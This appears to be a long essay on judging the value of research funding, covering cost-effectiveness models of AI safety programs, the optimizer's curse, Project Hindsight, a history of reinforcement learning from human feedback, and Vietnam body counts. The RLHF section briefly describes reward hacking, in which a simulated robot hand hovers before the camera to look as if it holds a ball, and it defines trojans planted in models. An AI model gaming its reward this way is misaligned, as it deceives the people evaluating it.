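| Student group at a top university | $350,000 | 50 | 140 | $7,000 |
| Research stipends for undergraduates | $50,000 | 17 | 340 | $2,900 |
| Trojan Detection Challenge, a prize | $65,000 | 26 | 390 | $2,500 |
| NeurIPS workshop | $110,000 | 360 | 3,300 | $310 |
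| NeurIPS social | $5,200 | 150 | 29,000 | $35 |
| One year's grant to a talented scientist | $500,000 | 84 | 170 | $6,000 |

By these estimates, the social is about 6,000 times as cost-effective as the Atlas Fellowship. Most of the gap comes from costs, which are the most reliable numbers in the table. Atlas cost about 1,700 times as much as the social, and the social produced 3.5 times as many QARYs. Even if the modelers had overestimated the social's benefit a thousandfold, it would still produce 29 QARYs per $1 million, compared with 4.7 for Atlas.

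But a funder with $1 million can't buy 29,000 QARYs this way. That would take 192 socials with about 58,000 attendees, all as likely as the first 300 to change their research. This is another example of the ratio fallacy, in which the smallest program gets the best score partly because it is small. The Center warned that socials don't scale as well as workshops or prizes.

The comparison is also incomplete for Atlas because the models leave out any value from the fellowship's aims besides technical safety research. Its key organizers were too busy to help with the estimates, although the modelers say they tried to make up for this by leaning toward optimism when they were very unsure.

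### The assumptions that matter most

The weight for relevance can change a result more than any other input. The Center gave a weight of 10 to research on trojans, which are hidden behaviors that someone plants in a model and that a particular input triggers. It then considered a hypothetical prize much like the Trojan Detection Challenge, but for research on AI systems that avoid seeking power, which it gave a weight of 100. This prize would produce 490 QARYs, compared with 26 for the Trojan Detection Challenge, with $15,000 less in prize money. A funder who thinks the two topics are equally important would see little difference between the prizes.

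The Center accepts that choosing between two plausible views about relevance could change the final result more than a thousandfold. It also had little evidence about how much each program changed what people worked on, so it asked people with experience of the programs what they believed and then adjusted the answers for consistency. It says this "is not a robust method for estimating such an important parameter."

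The gap between the social and the workshop depends on the modelers' assumption that the two events had fairly similar long-term effects on each person's research. The workshop produced 2.4 times as many QARYs at 21 times the cost, so the social looks about nine times as cost-effective. But the workshop offered research talks and paid prizes to authors who analyzed the catastrophic risks of their own work. If that changed people's research nine times as much as the modelers thought, the two events would be about equally cost-effective.

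The discount for delay matters most when a funder compares students with professionals. The Center reasoned that new research fields often grow exponentially, so someone who joins a field of 3 people has far more influence than someone who joins a field of 300. At a 20% discount, one research year today is worth 6 research years eight years from now, about when a student now halfway through college would finish a PhD. Others think the best safety research will need AI models more advanced than today's. For someone who thinks research becomes 20% more valuable with each year of delay, one research year today is worth only 0.23 research years eight years from now.

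These two views differ 26-fold on the value of a student's later research, enough to change how student programs rank against professional ones. The discount doesn't change the order of the professional programs, which all influence research right away. A funder who expects transformative AI within a few years, as Coefficient Giving does, has reason to use an even higher discount, because someone who attended Atlas as a high school student in 2023 would probably finish a PhD in the 2030s.

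Readers of *Cost-effectiveness of student programs for AI safety research* (2023), the companion post, asked how one scientist on the direct grant in the last row could produce 84 QARYs in a year. The modelers replied that the scientist works on trojans, which have a relevance weight of 10, and has ten times the average ability. Multiplying these gives 100, and small reductions for delay and productivity bring it down to 84.

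One reader then looked for the tenfold ability weight in the published code and could not find it. Every ability setting in the parameter files was 1, and the average ability was also 1 when the reader ran the models. The reader asked in the discussion where the 10 came from, but nobody answered. The modelers had already confirmed that they meant to include the weight, and the published figure must include it somehow, because the same arithmetic without it gives 8.4.

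Whether the grant outperforms the student group depends on this weight. The grant produces 170 QARYs per $1 million with the weight, slightly more than the group's 140, but only 17 without it, about an eighth of the group's figure.

### Why the winner is probably overrated

Even if none of the estimates is biased, the highest one in a ranking is likely to be too high. A program can rank first because it is very good or because the analyst overestimated it, and usually both are partly true. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper. In their simplest example, quoted in the Effective Altruism Forum's entry on the *Optimizer's curse*, an analyst estimates the value of three options that are all worth zero, with random errors that have a standard deviation of 1. On average, the highest estimate is 0.85 above the option's true value.

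The disappointment is smaller when the options' true values differ. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) replaced the published figures for that case because of a simulation error, but this conclusion still held.

Gelman (2026), in *The optimizer's curse*, stresses that the estimate for the chosen option tends to be too optimistic, but that the choice itself isn't necessarily bad. If all the estimates are equally uncertain, the option with the highest estimate is still the best bet.

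Choosing the option with the highest estimate can be a mistake when some estimates are much noisier than others. The blogger titotal, in *The best cause will disappoint you* (2026), simulated 30 charities whose true effects all came from the same distribution, with a standard deviation of 100 lives saved per $1 million. The errors in the estimates had a standard deviation of 50 lives for the 15 well-understood charities and 200 lives for the 15 speculative ones. The charity with the highest estimate was speculative 93% of the time, and the best of the well-understood charities was usually a better choice. A donor who ignored the speculative charities saved nearly twice as many lives as one who chose the highest estimate.

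Smith and Winkler's remedy is to pull each estimate toward what the analyst would have guessed before studying the option, and to pull noisier estimates further:

adjusted estimate = α × estimate + (1 − α) × prior guess

α = 1 / (1 + (spread of the errors / spread of the true values)²)

In titotal's example, the prior guess is that a charity saves no lives. For a well-understood charity, the ratio of the spreads is 50/100, so α is 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8, and an estimate of 250 lives becomes 200. For a speculative charity, the ratio is 200/100, so α is 0.2, and an estimate of 600 lives becomes 120. The well-understood charity is the better choice, although its original estimate was less than half the speculative charity's.

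The formula also works for QARYs, but the errors in QARY models multiply, so it makes more sense to measure them in factors of ten. Suppose a funder initially guesses that a typical program produces 300 QARYs per $1 million, and that the true values typically differ from this by a factor of 10 in either direction. The table shows how the highest and lowest estimates change for different sizes of error.

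| Typical error in an estimate | α | NeurIPS social | Atlas Fellowship | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 29,000 | 4.7 | 6,000-fold |
| Factor of 10 | 0.5 | 2,900 | 38 | 79-fold |
| Factor of 32 | 0.31 | 1,200 | 83 | 15-fold |
| Factor of 100 | 0.2 | 750 | 130 | 6-fold |

The social loses most of its lead. It stays ahead because the example treats both estimates as equally uncertain. A typical error of a factor of 100 is well within the thousandfold disagreement over relevance that the Center considers plausible.

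A real funder doesn't know these spreads. Estimating them would require a record of predicted and actual results, which doesn't exist for the programs in the QARY models. The correction can also be too large, as titotal notes, because programs often share the same errors. If the 20% discount is wrong, it is wrong for all the professional programs in nearly the same way, so it doesn't favor any of them over the others.

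GiveWell does not apply a general correction, partly because of such difficulties, and it thinks its close scrutiny of charities already reduces the problem. It does mark down some individual results. For example, it multiplies the measured benefit of deworming children by 0.13 because the evidence that deworming raises incomes comes almost entirely from follow-ups of one experiment. GiveWell also keeps a fund for charities backed by randomized trials. No trial supports any of the QARY estimates, so the case for marking them down is stronger.

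### Life-years per researcher

Other writers have tried to estimate how many lives a safety researcher saves instead of counting research-years. *Estimates of the expected utility gain of AI safety research* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives a deliberately low estimate and a best guess, which together took a couple of hours.

| | Low estimate | Best guess | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life at stake | 83 billion | 500 billion | 6 |
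| Expected cut in extinction risk from the whole field | 0.01 points | 2.5 points | 250 |
| Number of researchers | 10,000 | 2,500 | 4 |
| Years of life saved per researcher | 830 | 5 million | 6,000 |

The two answers also differ 6,000-fold. The largest part of that gap comes from the cut in risk, for which the author had no data. The low estimate is based on a 1% chance that the field lowers the risk by 1 percentage point, and the best guess on a 50% chance of a 5-point cut. The low estimate also spreads the work over 20 years and the best guess over 5, so the gap per year of work is about 24,000-fold. In the author's terms, a researcher saves one life per year of work on the low estimate and one every five minutes of work on the best guess.

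The author also tried an overestimate, assuming that everyone lives until the heat death of the universe and that the population grows by 2% a year until then, but the result was too large for a calculator. When a commenter asked whether much safety research might be unrelated to extinction, the author agreed that the numbers had "gigantic error bars" and said they were only meant to give a ballpark figure.

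This ballpark estimate is of limited use because it rules out very little. On the low estimate, a researcher does slightly less good than someone who gives £3,000 a year to an effective charity. On the best guess, a donor would need to give £62.5 million a year to do as much good as the researcher.

Both figures are also averages for the whole field, not marginal returns. A commenter on an earlier calculation, *Expected ethical value of a career in AI safety*, pointed out that 500 researchers would probably have much more than half the chance of success of 1,000.

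A more detailed calculation by a college student shows how easily a wrong input can go unnoticed. *What is the expected value of working on AI safety* (2026) estimated that one early-career researcher does as much good each year as $5.1 million in donations to GiveWell's charities. The student used a 0.75% chance of an AI catastrophe and credited it to the forecasting group Samotsvety. A member of the group wrote that its estimate, from 2022, was 25%. The student could not remember where 0.75% had come from, but thought it had probably been added unchecked while an AI model was finding sources.

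The result rises roughly in proportion to this input, so the correct figure would have turned $5.1 million into about $170 million. The student left the article as it was but added a correction, and now endorses it only as an illustration of what skeptical assumptions imply. Even that illustration relies on a guess, taken from a forum comment, that each doubling of research effort cuts the risk by 5%. One commenter also objected that the calculation ignored the harm safety research might do by making AI easier to sell. The QARY models leave out this possibility too, because their relevance weights cannot be negative.

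### The case for writing the numbers down

The Center for AI Safety knew that people might take its results too literally. It argued that anyone who chooses between programs already has beliefs about how many people each one reaches and how much it changes their research, and that writing these beliefs down as numbers lets others see which ones matter and where they disagree. The Center says it meant the models to support decisions, not determine them, and it invited people with different views to publish their own models.

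The response to the posts partly supports this. Because the code was public, readers could question the size of the social's effect, spot the mismatch in attendance and look for the missing ability weight. If a committee had announced only that it liked the social, readers would have had nothing to check. But publishing an assumption is only useful if someone answers questions about it. Nobody replied to the question about the ability weight, or to a reader who asked whether the Center had changed its own spending because of the results.

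Funders have built little like this since, and none seems to have published a newer ranking of AI safety programs by research-years.

The closest successor is a tool from the research organization Rethink Priorities that compares projects in global health, animal welfare and the prevention of catastrophes. Users supply the inputs, and the software runs the calculation many times with randomly drawn values to produce a range instead of a single number. It also accounts for the possibility that a project does harm. According to a commenter on the student's *What is the expected value of working on AI safety*, the default settings give a small AI alignment project a 96.4% chance of having no effect, and a 30% chance of being harmful if it does have one. People use the tool to rank very speculative projects, but titotal could find no discussion of the optimizer's curse in connection with it.

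### Which comparisons hold up

The QARY models are most reliable when they compare two versions of the same program, because most of the doubtful weights then cancel out. The Center for AI Safety estimated that the NeurIPS workshop would produce 360 QARYs on its full budget of $110,000, or 250 QARYs for $35,000 if it cut prizes by $75,000. The first $35,000 buys about 7,000 QARYs per $1 million, while the extra prize money buys about 1,500. Changing the discount or the weight for relevance would move both figures together. The modelers partly guessed how many more researchers take part when the prizes are larger, so that number remains uncertain. The Center could test it by offering smaller prizes one year.

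The social would also still be worth holding at least once, even if the estimate of 150 QARYs were more than 100 times too high. To match the direct grant's 170 QARYs per $1 million, a $5,200 event has to produce only 0.9 QARYs, which it would do if one average scientist spent a year on adversarial robustness instead of something irrelevant. If nobody changed their research, the funder would lose $5,200.

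Atlas does worse than the student group on most assumptions. The two produced about the same number of QARYs, but Atlas cost 26 times as much. A funder could still prefer Atlas for its other aims, or because they believe future research is worth at least as much as research today. At very low discount rates, the student group ties for last place among the student programs.

The models can't show whether a student group is better than a grant to a talented scientist, because the answer depends on the ability weight. They also can't show whether a prize for one topic is better than a prize for another, or that the social was better than the workshop. To compare those two events, the Center would need to know how each one affected people's research. The Center suggests that future studies compare participants' research records before and after a program with those of similar people who didn't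 take part.

Such a study might work for a student group, where a large share of the members could change their plans. It would almost certainly fail for the social, where the estimated effect is a one in five chance that one person in 400 changes topic. The study would most likely find that nobody did, whether or not the estimate was right.

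## Tracing results back to the research that produced them

A funder can also start from something that already works and look for the research behind it. The Pentagon tried this on a large scale in the 1960s. It knew roughly what it had spent on research since World War II, and its new weapons were clearly better than the old ones. Officials hoped to trace the improvement back to the research and calculate a return.

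### Project Hindsight

In July 1965 Harold Brown, who had earlier commissioned Kent's work on limiting damage, ordered a study called Project Hindsight. The department had spent about $10 billion on scientific and technical research between 1945 and 1963. Critics suspected that much of this research brought little return, or that civilian agencies such as NASA could supply the same knowledge. According to its final report, *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969), the study aimed to find out which management practices made research useful and to measure how much research had improved the cost-effectiveness of new weapons.

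Teams of military and civilian scientists and engineers examined 20 systems, including the Minuteman and Polaris missiles, a howitzer, two sea mines, a night-vision scope, a cargo aircraft and a navigation satellite. Where possible, the project chose systems that had replaced an older system that did much the same job. Each team looked for science or technology that the new system used and the old one lacked. It asked the new system's engineers where each idea had come from, then asked the people they named, and so on until it reached the originator.

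The project called each step in such a chain an event. An event began with a new idea and ended when someone first showed that the idea worked. The median event cost about $45,000 for technology that the Pentagon paid for. Making the result ready for use then cost about 15 times as much. The teams documented 710 events, which they thought was between a third and a half of the total.

As a check, two teams separately traced the research behind the Mark 46 torpedo. One found almost 40% more events than the other, and its list included about 90% of the other team's events. The two lists gave much the same picture of who had paid for the work and who had done it. If the searches had been independent, the overlap would suggest that the larger list was about 90% complete, but the project estimated that it was less than 70% complete. The overlap was probably high because both teams were finding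 the events that were easiest to find.

The teams also recorded what each group of researchers had been trying to do.

| Purpose of the work | Share of events |
|---|---|
| A particular weapon or weapon concept | 61% |
| Defense technology in general, such as better rocket fuels | 27% |
| Science directed at a known problem | 9% |
| Commercial products | 3% |
| Undirected science | Less than 0.5% |

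Undirected science meant research that started from curiosity about a phenomenon and ended with a report to other scientists. It accounted for one or two of the 710 events. In a 1967 summary of the results in the journal *Science*, Chalmers Sherwin, the official who oversaw the project, and Colonel Raymond Isenson, its director, put the share at 0.3%.

The median delay between a discovery in directed science and its use in a new weapon was nine years, while some undirected research took 20 years or more to be used. About two thirds of the events happened before engineers began designing the system that used them, which means that much of the research was not a response to problems in that design. The remaining third happened after design had begun, which surprised some managers. In at least three cases, including the cargo aircraft, development began after someone had assured the Pentagon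 that all the necessary knowledge already existed, but the list of events showed that it did not.

The Pentagon had paid directly for 85% of the events, and defense companies for another 9%. Other agencies and industry had spent about $6 billion on research over the same period. If all research had been equally likely to end up in a weapon, they would have paid for nearly 40% of the events. The project concluded that the Pentagon could not rely on others to do its research. That is probably right for torpedo engines and missile guidance, which few others had a reason to study. But the Pentagon's own staff traced the events, and they knew its programs and records best, so the combined 94% may be somewhat high.

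### Why nobody could calculate the return

Brown's second aim required a measure of the return on each dollar of research, which the project called a value-cost index. The project asked economists at RAND and the Institute for Defense Analyses to devise one, but they had not found a workable index when the Pentagon dropped that part of the study in favor of other work. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering attributed the failure to three features of research.

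One advance usually contributes to many weapons. At least 20% of the events turned up in more than one of the 20 systems, and the teams believed that over 80% had contributed to three or more uses elsewhere. Suppose a $45,000 experiment leads to a cheaper gyroscope that goes into four missiles. An analyst who studies one missile has to decide how much of the $45,000 to charge to it, and an analyst who studies the experiment has to find all four missiles and add up what the gyroscope was worth in each.

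Complex systems also need more new knowledge for the same improvement. The new howitzer was light enough for a helicopter to carry and fired about 40% farther than the old one. These improvements took five to seven events, such as a better steel and a way of welding aluminum. A roughly comparable improvement from Minuteman I to Minuteman II took about 50. Measured by improvement per event, the howitzer's researchers look seven to ten times as productive as the missile's, but the difference came from the weapons they worked on.

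The most serious difficulty was that the advances worked jointly. The consulting firm Arthur D. Little had met this problem in a pilot study, *Management Factors Affecting Research and Exploratory Development* (Bastress, Bovarnick et al., 1965), which traced 87 events behind six weapons. The Mark 46 torpedo's guidance system searched the water quickly, but this was useful only because the torpedo was fast. The speed came from a new fuel and motor, which required a better propeller and less noise. Of the several hundred ideas they examined, Bastress and colleagues considered only two to be major breakthroughs, one of them the transistor. The other advances were modest, and the gain came from combining them.

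Without an index, the final report gave rough estimates of what the old technology would have cost. One new naval radar did the work of 40 radars from the end of the Second World War. Matching it with the old radars would have taken 39 extra ships at more than $15 million each, while the new radar cost $1.5 million. That implies a saving of nearly $600 million, but no navy would have bought 39 ships for this purpose. The new radar was worth at most what the Navy would have paid for the extra coverage, which could be far less.

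The report also argued that research had saved the country many times its cost. Even if true, that is an average return, and a critic who wanted to cut the budget was asking about the return on the last billion spent.

### Three contributions and 300% of the credit

To simplify, suppose the torpedo needs a new motor, a new propeller and a new guidance system, and is worthless if any one is missing. Without the motor funder's grant, there would be no torpedo, so that funder can claim 100% of the value. The other two funders can make the same claim, so the credit adds up to 300%.

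In 1953 the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who spent much of his career at RAND, published a rule for dividing credit in which the shares always add up to 100%. The rule credits each contribution with the value it adds when it arrives, averaged over every order in which the contributions could arrive one at a time. In this example the torpedo is worth nothing until the last part arrives, so in any given order the last part gets all the credit. Three parts can arrive in six orders, and each part comes last in two of them, so each gets a third of the credit.

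The table compares the two methods in this case and two others.

| Situation | Credit by asking what would be lost | Shapley shares |
|---|---|---|
| All three parts are essential | 100%, 100%, 100% | 33%, 33%, 33% |
| The torpedo keeps 70% of its value with the old guidance | Motor 100%, propeller 100%, guidance 30% | 45%, 45%, 10% |
| All three are essential, but two laboratories invent the same guidance | Motor 100%, propeller 100%, each laboratory 0% | 42%, 42%, 8%, 8% |

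Shapley shares are useful for dividing credit after the fact, but they can mislead a funder who is deciding what to pay for. Suppose the torpedo is worth $100 million, each of its three essential parts costs $40 million to develop, and other funders have already paid for two of them. The last part's Shapley share is $33 million, which is less than its cost. But its counterfactual impact is the full $100 million, because the other two parts are useless without it, so it is worth funding. Counterfactual impact can mislead too, if three funders decide at the same time and each counts on the other two. Each expects $100 million of value for $40 million, but together they spend $120 million on a torpedo worth $100 million. They can avoid this by comparing the whole project's cost with its value before any of them commits.

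Shapley's rule would not have fixed the problem with the value-cost index either. It requires a value for every combination of contributions, including those nobody built. Three contributions have eight combinations, but 100 have more than 10^30, and Hindsight's teams found 100 to 150 contributions to most systems.

The project gave every event in a system equal weight, arguing that a transistor would do little for a missile's computer if the other components were still large and leaky and the power came from lead batteries. If every event was essential, equal weights match Shapley shares. But engineers could often have used an older part with some loss of performance, like the old guidance in the table. In those cases, equal weighting gives a small improvement as much credit as the motor. The final report also acknowledged that an event used in several systems must be worth more than an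 event used in one, but its totals still counted them equally.

### Researchers who broke with their peers

Some of the important scientific contributions came from people the recognized experts of the time thought were wrong. The project found a common pattern in a sample of these cases. The researchers and their peers knew about each other's work and disagreed sharply about which approach to pursue. The researcher who turned out to be right left the group and found money elsewhere. In at least four cases, the disputed idea became the dominant technology.

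The final report concluded that every field of science and technology needs several sources of funding. It also warned against requiring senior managers to approve research on the basis of cost-effectiveness. At the time of the dispute, nobody could estimate the cost or the benefit well enough to justify the work, so a strict test would probably have stopped all four.

The teams did not count the researchers who broke with their peers and were wrong, so their cases can't show that a funder should usually side with a dissenter. The cases do show that some dissenters are right, which is enough to support the conclusion when early tests are cheap. If 1 in 20 dissenters' ideas worked and each test cost $45,000, finding one that worked would cost about $900,000.

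Having several funders improves a good but unpopular proposal's chance of funding only if they judge it independently. Suppose each funder has a 70% chance of rejecting such a proposal. If four funders decide independently, the chance that at least one accepts it is 76%. If all four rely on the same reviewers, the chance is still 30%, the same as with a single funder.

### What the count left out

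Hindsight's figures on undirected science angered many scientists. The Pentagon circulated a first version of the report in 1966. The journalist Daniel Greenberg reported in *Science* that the report's wording on basic research became milder after officials at the National Science Foundation, which funds much of that research, expressed concern.

The strongest objection is that the teams did not look back far enough, generally stopping at 1945 for technology and at about 1935 for science. The final report conceded that if they had counted each use of Newton's laws, Maxwell's equations or Ohm's law, those uses would have far outnumbered all the recent events. It said that nobody could draw a valid conclusion from the project about the long-term value of undirected research. Bastress and colleagues had run into the same problem when they interviewed inventors. By the time an inventor used basic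 knowledge, it was usually in the textbooks, and the inventor did not know who had discovered it.

Comparing each weapon with its predecessor also favored engineering. A new missile relies on mostly the same physics as the one it replaces, so the comparison leaves that physics out.

The results also depended on how the project defined directed research. It traced eight events in the history of the transistor and classified all of them as directed, because they took place at Bell Telephone Laboratories, which worked on practical applications. Classifying them by what the physicists were doing, rather than by who employed them, might have made some of the eight undirected, and that alone could have multiplied the count of undirected events.

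Training did not show up as events, but nearly everyone who contributed to an event had a degree. Half of those with doctorates had earned them at the 23 universities that received the most Pentagon research money, which awarded only a quarter of the country's doctorates in the physical sciences and engineering. The project team took this as evidence that funding university research produces useful people, but admitted that these were also well-known universities that attracted the best students.

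The teams looked only at weapons that the services had bought or were developing, and at research those weapons used. They had no record of what the rest of the $10 billion had paid for, so they could not say what share of projects succeeded. They also could not show that the failed projects lacked the management practices they admired. It was hard even to say which research had failed, because judging it by whether its own weapon succeeded would miss its later uses. The Navaho cruise missile never entered service, but the guidance systems, computers and rocket engines that engineers developed for it later went into Minuteman, Polaris and other systems.

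The economists David Mowery and Nathan Rosenberg, in *The Influence of Market Demand upon Innovation* (1979), criticized Hindsight and several other studies that had traced innovations to a need. They argued that needs are practically unlimited, so finding that a successful innovation met one explains little. Navies had always wanted faster and quieter torpedoes, but engineers did not know how to build them until the 1950s. This weakens a finding Hindsight emphasized, that in about 85% of cases someone had brought the researchers a problem to solve. Plenty of people had probably also brought problems to researchers who could not solve them, and the teams had no reason to interview those researchers.

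### TRACES and the longer view

The National Science Foundation paid for its own study, which the research institute of the Illinois Institute of Technology published in 1968 as *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science*, or TRACES. It covered five civilian innovations: the oral contraceptive pill, the videotape recorder, the electron microscope, magnetic ceramics called ferrites, and matrix isolation, a way of studying unstable chemicals by trapping them in a frozen gas. The researchers traced each one back as far as they could find relevant work, often 50 years or more.

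They identified about 340 events and reached nearly the opposite conclusion.

| | Hindsight | TRACES |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 20 military systems | 5 civilian innovations |
| How far back | About 20 years | 50 years or more |
| Research with no application in mind | Less than 0.5% of events | About 70% |
| Research aimed at a practical goal | Nearly all the rest | About 20% |
| Development and application | Not a separate group | About 10% |

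If TRACES had covered only the 10 years before each innovation, it would have missed most of the research done with no application in mind. Such research was most common 20 to 30 years before the innovation, and about 90% of it was complete 10 years before. The shorter window would have included only about 24 of roughly 240 such events. If all the other 100 or so events fell within those 10 years, the share of research with no application in mind would have dropped from 70% to about 19%. Some of those other events were earlier, so the actual share would have been higher.

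The window does not explain the whole gap, since 19% is still far more than 0.5%. TRACES also chose different kinds of innovation, such as the electron microscope, which depends on 20th-century physics in a way that a lighter howitzer does not. Each study also reached the conclusion that suited the agency that paid for it, which is a reason to be careful with both. The choice of cases, dates and definitions was enough to produce those conclusions without any falsification.

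Both results can be true. Recent, practical work accounts for most of the differences between this year's product and the last one, but both products depend mostly on older science. Neither percentage shows a funder what to fund next, though. The older science is already in textbooks and free to reuse, and the usefulness of 1930 science by 1960 is only weak evidence about which science to fund now.

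### The Army tries again

In 2004 Thomas Killion, who ran the Army's science and technology programs, asked for a new set of studies, hoping that past successes would help him manage current research. *Critical Technology Events in the Development of Selected Army Weapons Systems* (Lyons, Chait and Long, 2006) summarized the results for the Abrams tank, the Apache helicopter, and the Stinger and Javelin missiles.

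They counted 134 critical technology events, although their figures for the separate systems add up to 136. Their definition was broader than Hindsight's and included management decisions, such as choosing a gas turbine over a diesel engine for the tank, and ideas that the Army developed but did not use.

The sources of the events varied with the technology. The Army's own laboratories were crucial for the tank's armor and guns. Industry's experience with earlier missiles mattered most for the Stinger and the Javelin, though DARPA paid for the design of the infrared sensor that the Javelin needed to detect its target. This breakdown is more useful to a manager than a single ranking of laboratories against companies, because it suggests which kinds of expertise the Army has to keep on its own staff.

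Lyons and colleagues again compared each weapon with its predecessor and found that most events came late in development. This time they said plainly that the result followed from the method. They could have traced the tank's infrared sights back to quantum theory in the early 20th century and found events all along the way, but this would not have helped the Army decide what to do next. They compared basic research to prospecting and later development to mining, and warned readers not to conclude from a count of successful mines that prospecting was a waste. They did not try to calculate a return.

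### The history of a safety technique

Reinforcement learning from human feedback is a good test of the method for AI safety, because researchers concerned about safety did much of the work and AI companies have adopted it widely. People compare two answers from a model and pick the better one. A second model learns to predict their choices by giving each answer a score, and the developer then trains the original model to produce answers that score well. The usual formula for the scores is

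probability that people prefer A to B = e^a / (e^a + e^b),

where a and b are the scores of the two answers. If A scores 2 and B scores 1, the formula predicts that people will pick A about 73% of the time.

A trace in Hindsight's style might produce a list like the one below, which is far from complete.

| Year | Contribution | Where | Main purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1929 | Ernst Zermelo's way of rating players from wins and losses | German university | Chess tournaments |
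| 1952 | Bradley and Terry's model of paired comparisons | US agricultural research station | Statistics of preference tests |
| 1992 | Ronald Williams's method for training a neural network from a score | US university | Machine learning in general |
| 2009 | Knox and Stone's system for training a program with a person's feedback | US university | Making machines easier to teach |
| 2011 | Akrour and colleagues' method for learning from a person's rankings | French university | Robotics |
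| 2017 | The transformer, the design behind modern language models | Google | Translation |
| 2017 | Proximal policy optimization, a more stable training method | OpenAI | Machine learning in general |
| 2017 | Christiano and colleagues' training of neural networks from human comparisons | OpenAI and DeepMind | Safety |
| 2019 | First use of the method on large language models | OpenAI | Safety |
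| 2020 | Summaries that people preferred to human-written ones | OpenAI | Safety |
| 2022 | InstructGPT, a model trained to follow instructions | OpenAI | Safety and a better product |

Safety was a main purpose of four of the six events since 2015, or 67%, but of only four of all eleven, or 36%. Adding the invention of neural networks or the statistics behind them would lower the share further. The share depends on the start date, so a funder who wanted to make safety research look productive could choose 2015, while a skeptic could choose 1929.

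The recent part of the chain is well documented. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated robot to do a backflip from about 900 human comparisons, without anyone defining a backflip. Some of the same people then worked on the language models of 2019 and 2020. By 2022 people preferred the answers of a small InstructGPT model to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times larger. This is good evidence that safety researchers developed a method that companies wanted. Judged by adoption, the method may be the field's greatest success.

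Any funder's contribution is much harder to trace. In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, announced a $30 million grant to OpenAI over three years. The backflip paper appeared that June, so the grant cannot have contributed much to it. The money may have helped with the later language models, but it supported the whole organization. Open Philanthropy also said it expected most of the benefit to come from its partnership with OpenAI, not from the funding itself. No record shows which experiments OpenAI would have dropped without the grant.

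Other teams might also have developed the method soon afterward. Researchers in France and Texas had already published much of the idea, but they lacked the large neural networks that arrived a few years later. OpenAI's team gained about two years if someone else would have done the same work in 2019, and more if nobody else had thought language models were worth training this way. A list of events can't show which is true, because that depends on what would have happened without the team's work.

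The trace also doesn't show whether reinforcement learning from human feedback has made a catastrophe less likely. The technique makes models more helpful and less likely to give offensive or dangerous answers, but it is open to reward hacking because people don't always prefer what is true or safe. In one early test, a simulated robot hand learned to hover between the camera and a ball so that it appeared to be holding the ball. The technique also helped make ChatGPT a commercial success, which drew money into building more powerful models.

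Paul Christiano, who led the 2017 work, argued in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* (2023) that the work had been good on balance, partly because companies would soon have found other ways to make their models useful. This is plausible, but if true, it reduces the work's benefit as well as its harm. The more likely it is that others would have made models follow instructions anyway, the less credit the researchers can take for it.

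Starting from a successful technique also leaves out everything else that safety researchers were trying at the time. Some worked on mathematical theories of how an ideal agent should reason, and others on having two AI systems debate while a person judged. The table omits these projects because they did not lead to this technique, but they may still have trained people or ruled out bad ideas, just as the Navaho program produced parts for other missiles. Resolution's Geoffrey Irving worked on both debate and the 2019 language models.

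A funder could avoid this bias by tracing forward as well. Bastress and colleagues did some of this, starting from a piece of research and looking for weapons that used it. For AI safety, someone could take every grant from a single year, say 2017, and record what each project produced, who used it and where the researchers went next. This would show how many grants led to nothing, which Hindsight could not show.

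## What happens when a measure is rewarded

If funders used a record of what past grants produced to decide who got the next one, researchers would have a reason to put effort into making their record look better, as well as into the research. The US military had this problem in Vietnam, where officers' careers came to depend on figures they reported themselves.

Commanders in Normandy in 1944 could follow their progress on a map, but Vietnam had no front line, so the American headquarters in Saigon, the Military Assistance Command, Vietnam (MACV), looked for other measures. In *No Sure Victory*, a history of the Army's measures, Daddis (2009) finds that MACV counted almost everything, including 167 million propaganda leaflets, and not just enemy dead, as many histories say. One briefing for its commander, General William Westmoreland, used 65 charts. The staff rarely worked out which figures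 had anything to do with winning the war, and officers in the field paid most attention to the ones their superiors asked about.

### Body counts

Westmoreland's first aim in 1966 was to kill enemy soldiers faster than the enemy could replace them. To know whether that was happening, MACV needed to estimate enemy losses, so units had to count bodies after each fight. On paper, a unit could report only bodies that someone had counted, and only those of men of fighting age or people known to have carried arms.

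The count soon became a way of judging officers. Many of them held a command for only six months, according to History News Network's *In Praise of Douglas Kinnard*. Winning over a village could take years, but they could report a high count before their command ended. When McNamara visited one division in October 1966, he complained that its count was lower than another's. An obituary, *Douglas Kinnard, Army brigadier general and professor, dies at 91* (2013), says Kinnard overheard a colonel in Vietnam explain that the Viet Cong were getting harder to find. A general replied that brigade commanders weren't hard to find, suggesting that he could replace those whose counts were low.

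The 25th Infantry Division ran a contest among its platoons. A platoon earned 10 points for each "possible body count", 100 for a captured machine gun or similar weapon, and 200 for a captured radio. It lost 500 points for each American killed. The contest rewarded possible kills even though MACV's rules did not allow units to report them.

Officers responded by changing their reports and how they fought. Late in 1965, MACV's chief of staff demanded a count of enemy casualties from a besieged camp before its commander, Major Charles Beckwith, had sent anyone outside. Beckwith refused to guess, and by the time he reported 40, officials in Saigon had announced five times as many. Some units counted canteens when artillery had left too little of the bodies to identify, and many classed every dead Vietnamese as Viet Cong. Daddis describes how the pressure also led commanders to use more firepower,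 which turned villagers against them, and to neglect the slower work of protecting villages. After American soldiers killed more than 300 unarmed civilians at My Lai in March 1968, MACV gave their brigade a special commendation for its high body count.

The best evidence of how officers saw the body count is a 1974 survey by Kinnard, who left the Army and became a political scientist. He sent 60 questions to 173 generals who had commanded in Vietnam, according to Frank Jones's *Post-War Truth Telling*. Of the 64% who answered, 61% said that body counts were "often inflated", and 55% called the ratio of enemy to American dead a misleading way to estimate progress. One wrote that many commanders "resorted to false reports to prevent their own relief", meaning their dismissal. Hindsight may have affected the answers, and more than a third of the generals did not reply. But the generals had little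 to gain from admitting this, and younger officers gave similar accounts in a 1970 Army study quoted in Wikipedia's *Vietnam War body count controversy*, describing quotas and orders to recount until they had enough.

The survey doesn't show how large the exaggeration was. Enthoven's systems analysis office estimated that enemy deaths were 29% below MACV's figure for 1966 and 34% below it for 1967. The office could not tell how much of the gap came from double counting, false reports or civilians counted as enemy dead. Other studies concluded that the counts were, if anything, too low, presumably because troops never found many of the dead. Overcounting and undercounting could roughly cancel in the national total but would not cancel for each colonel, so the count would still be a poor guide to whom to promote.

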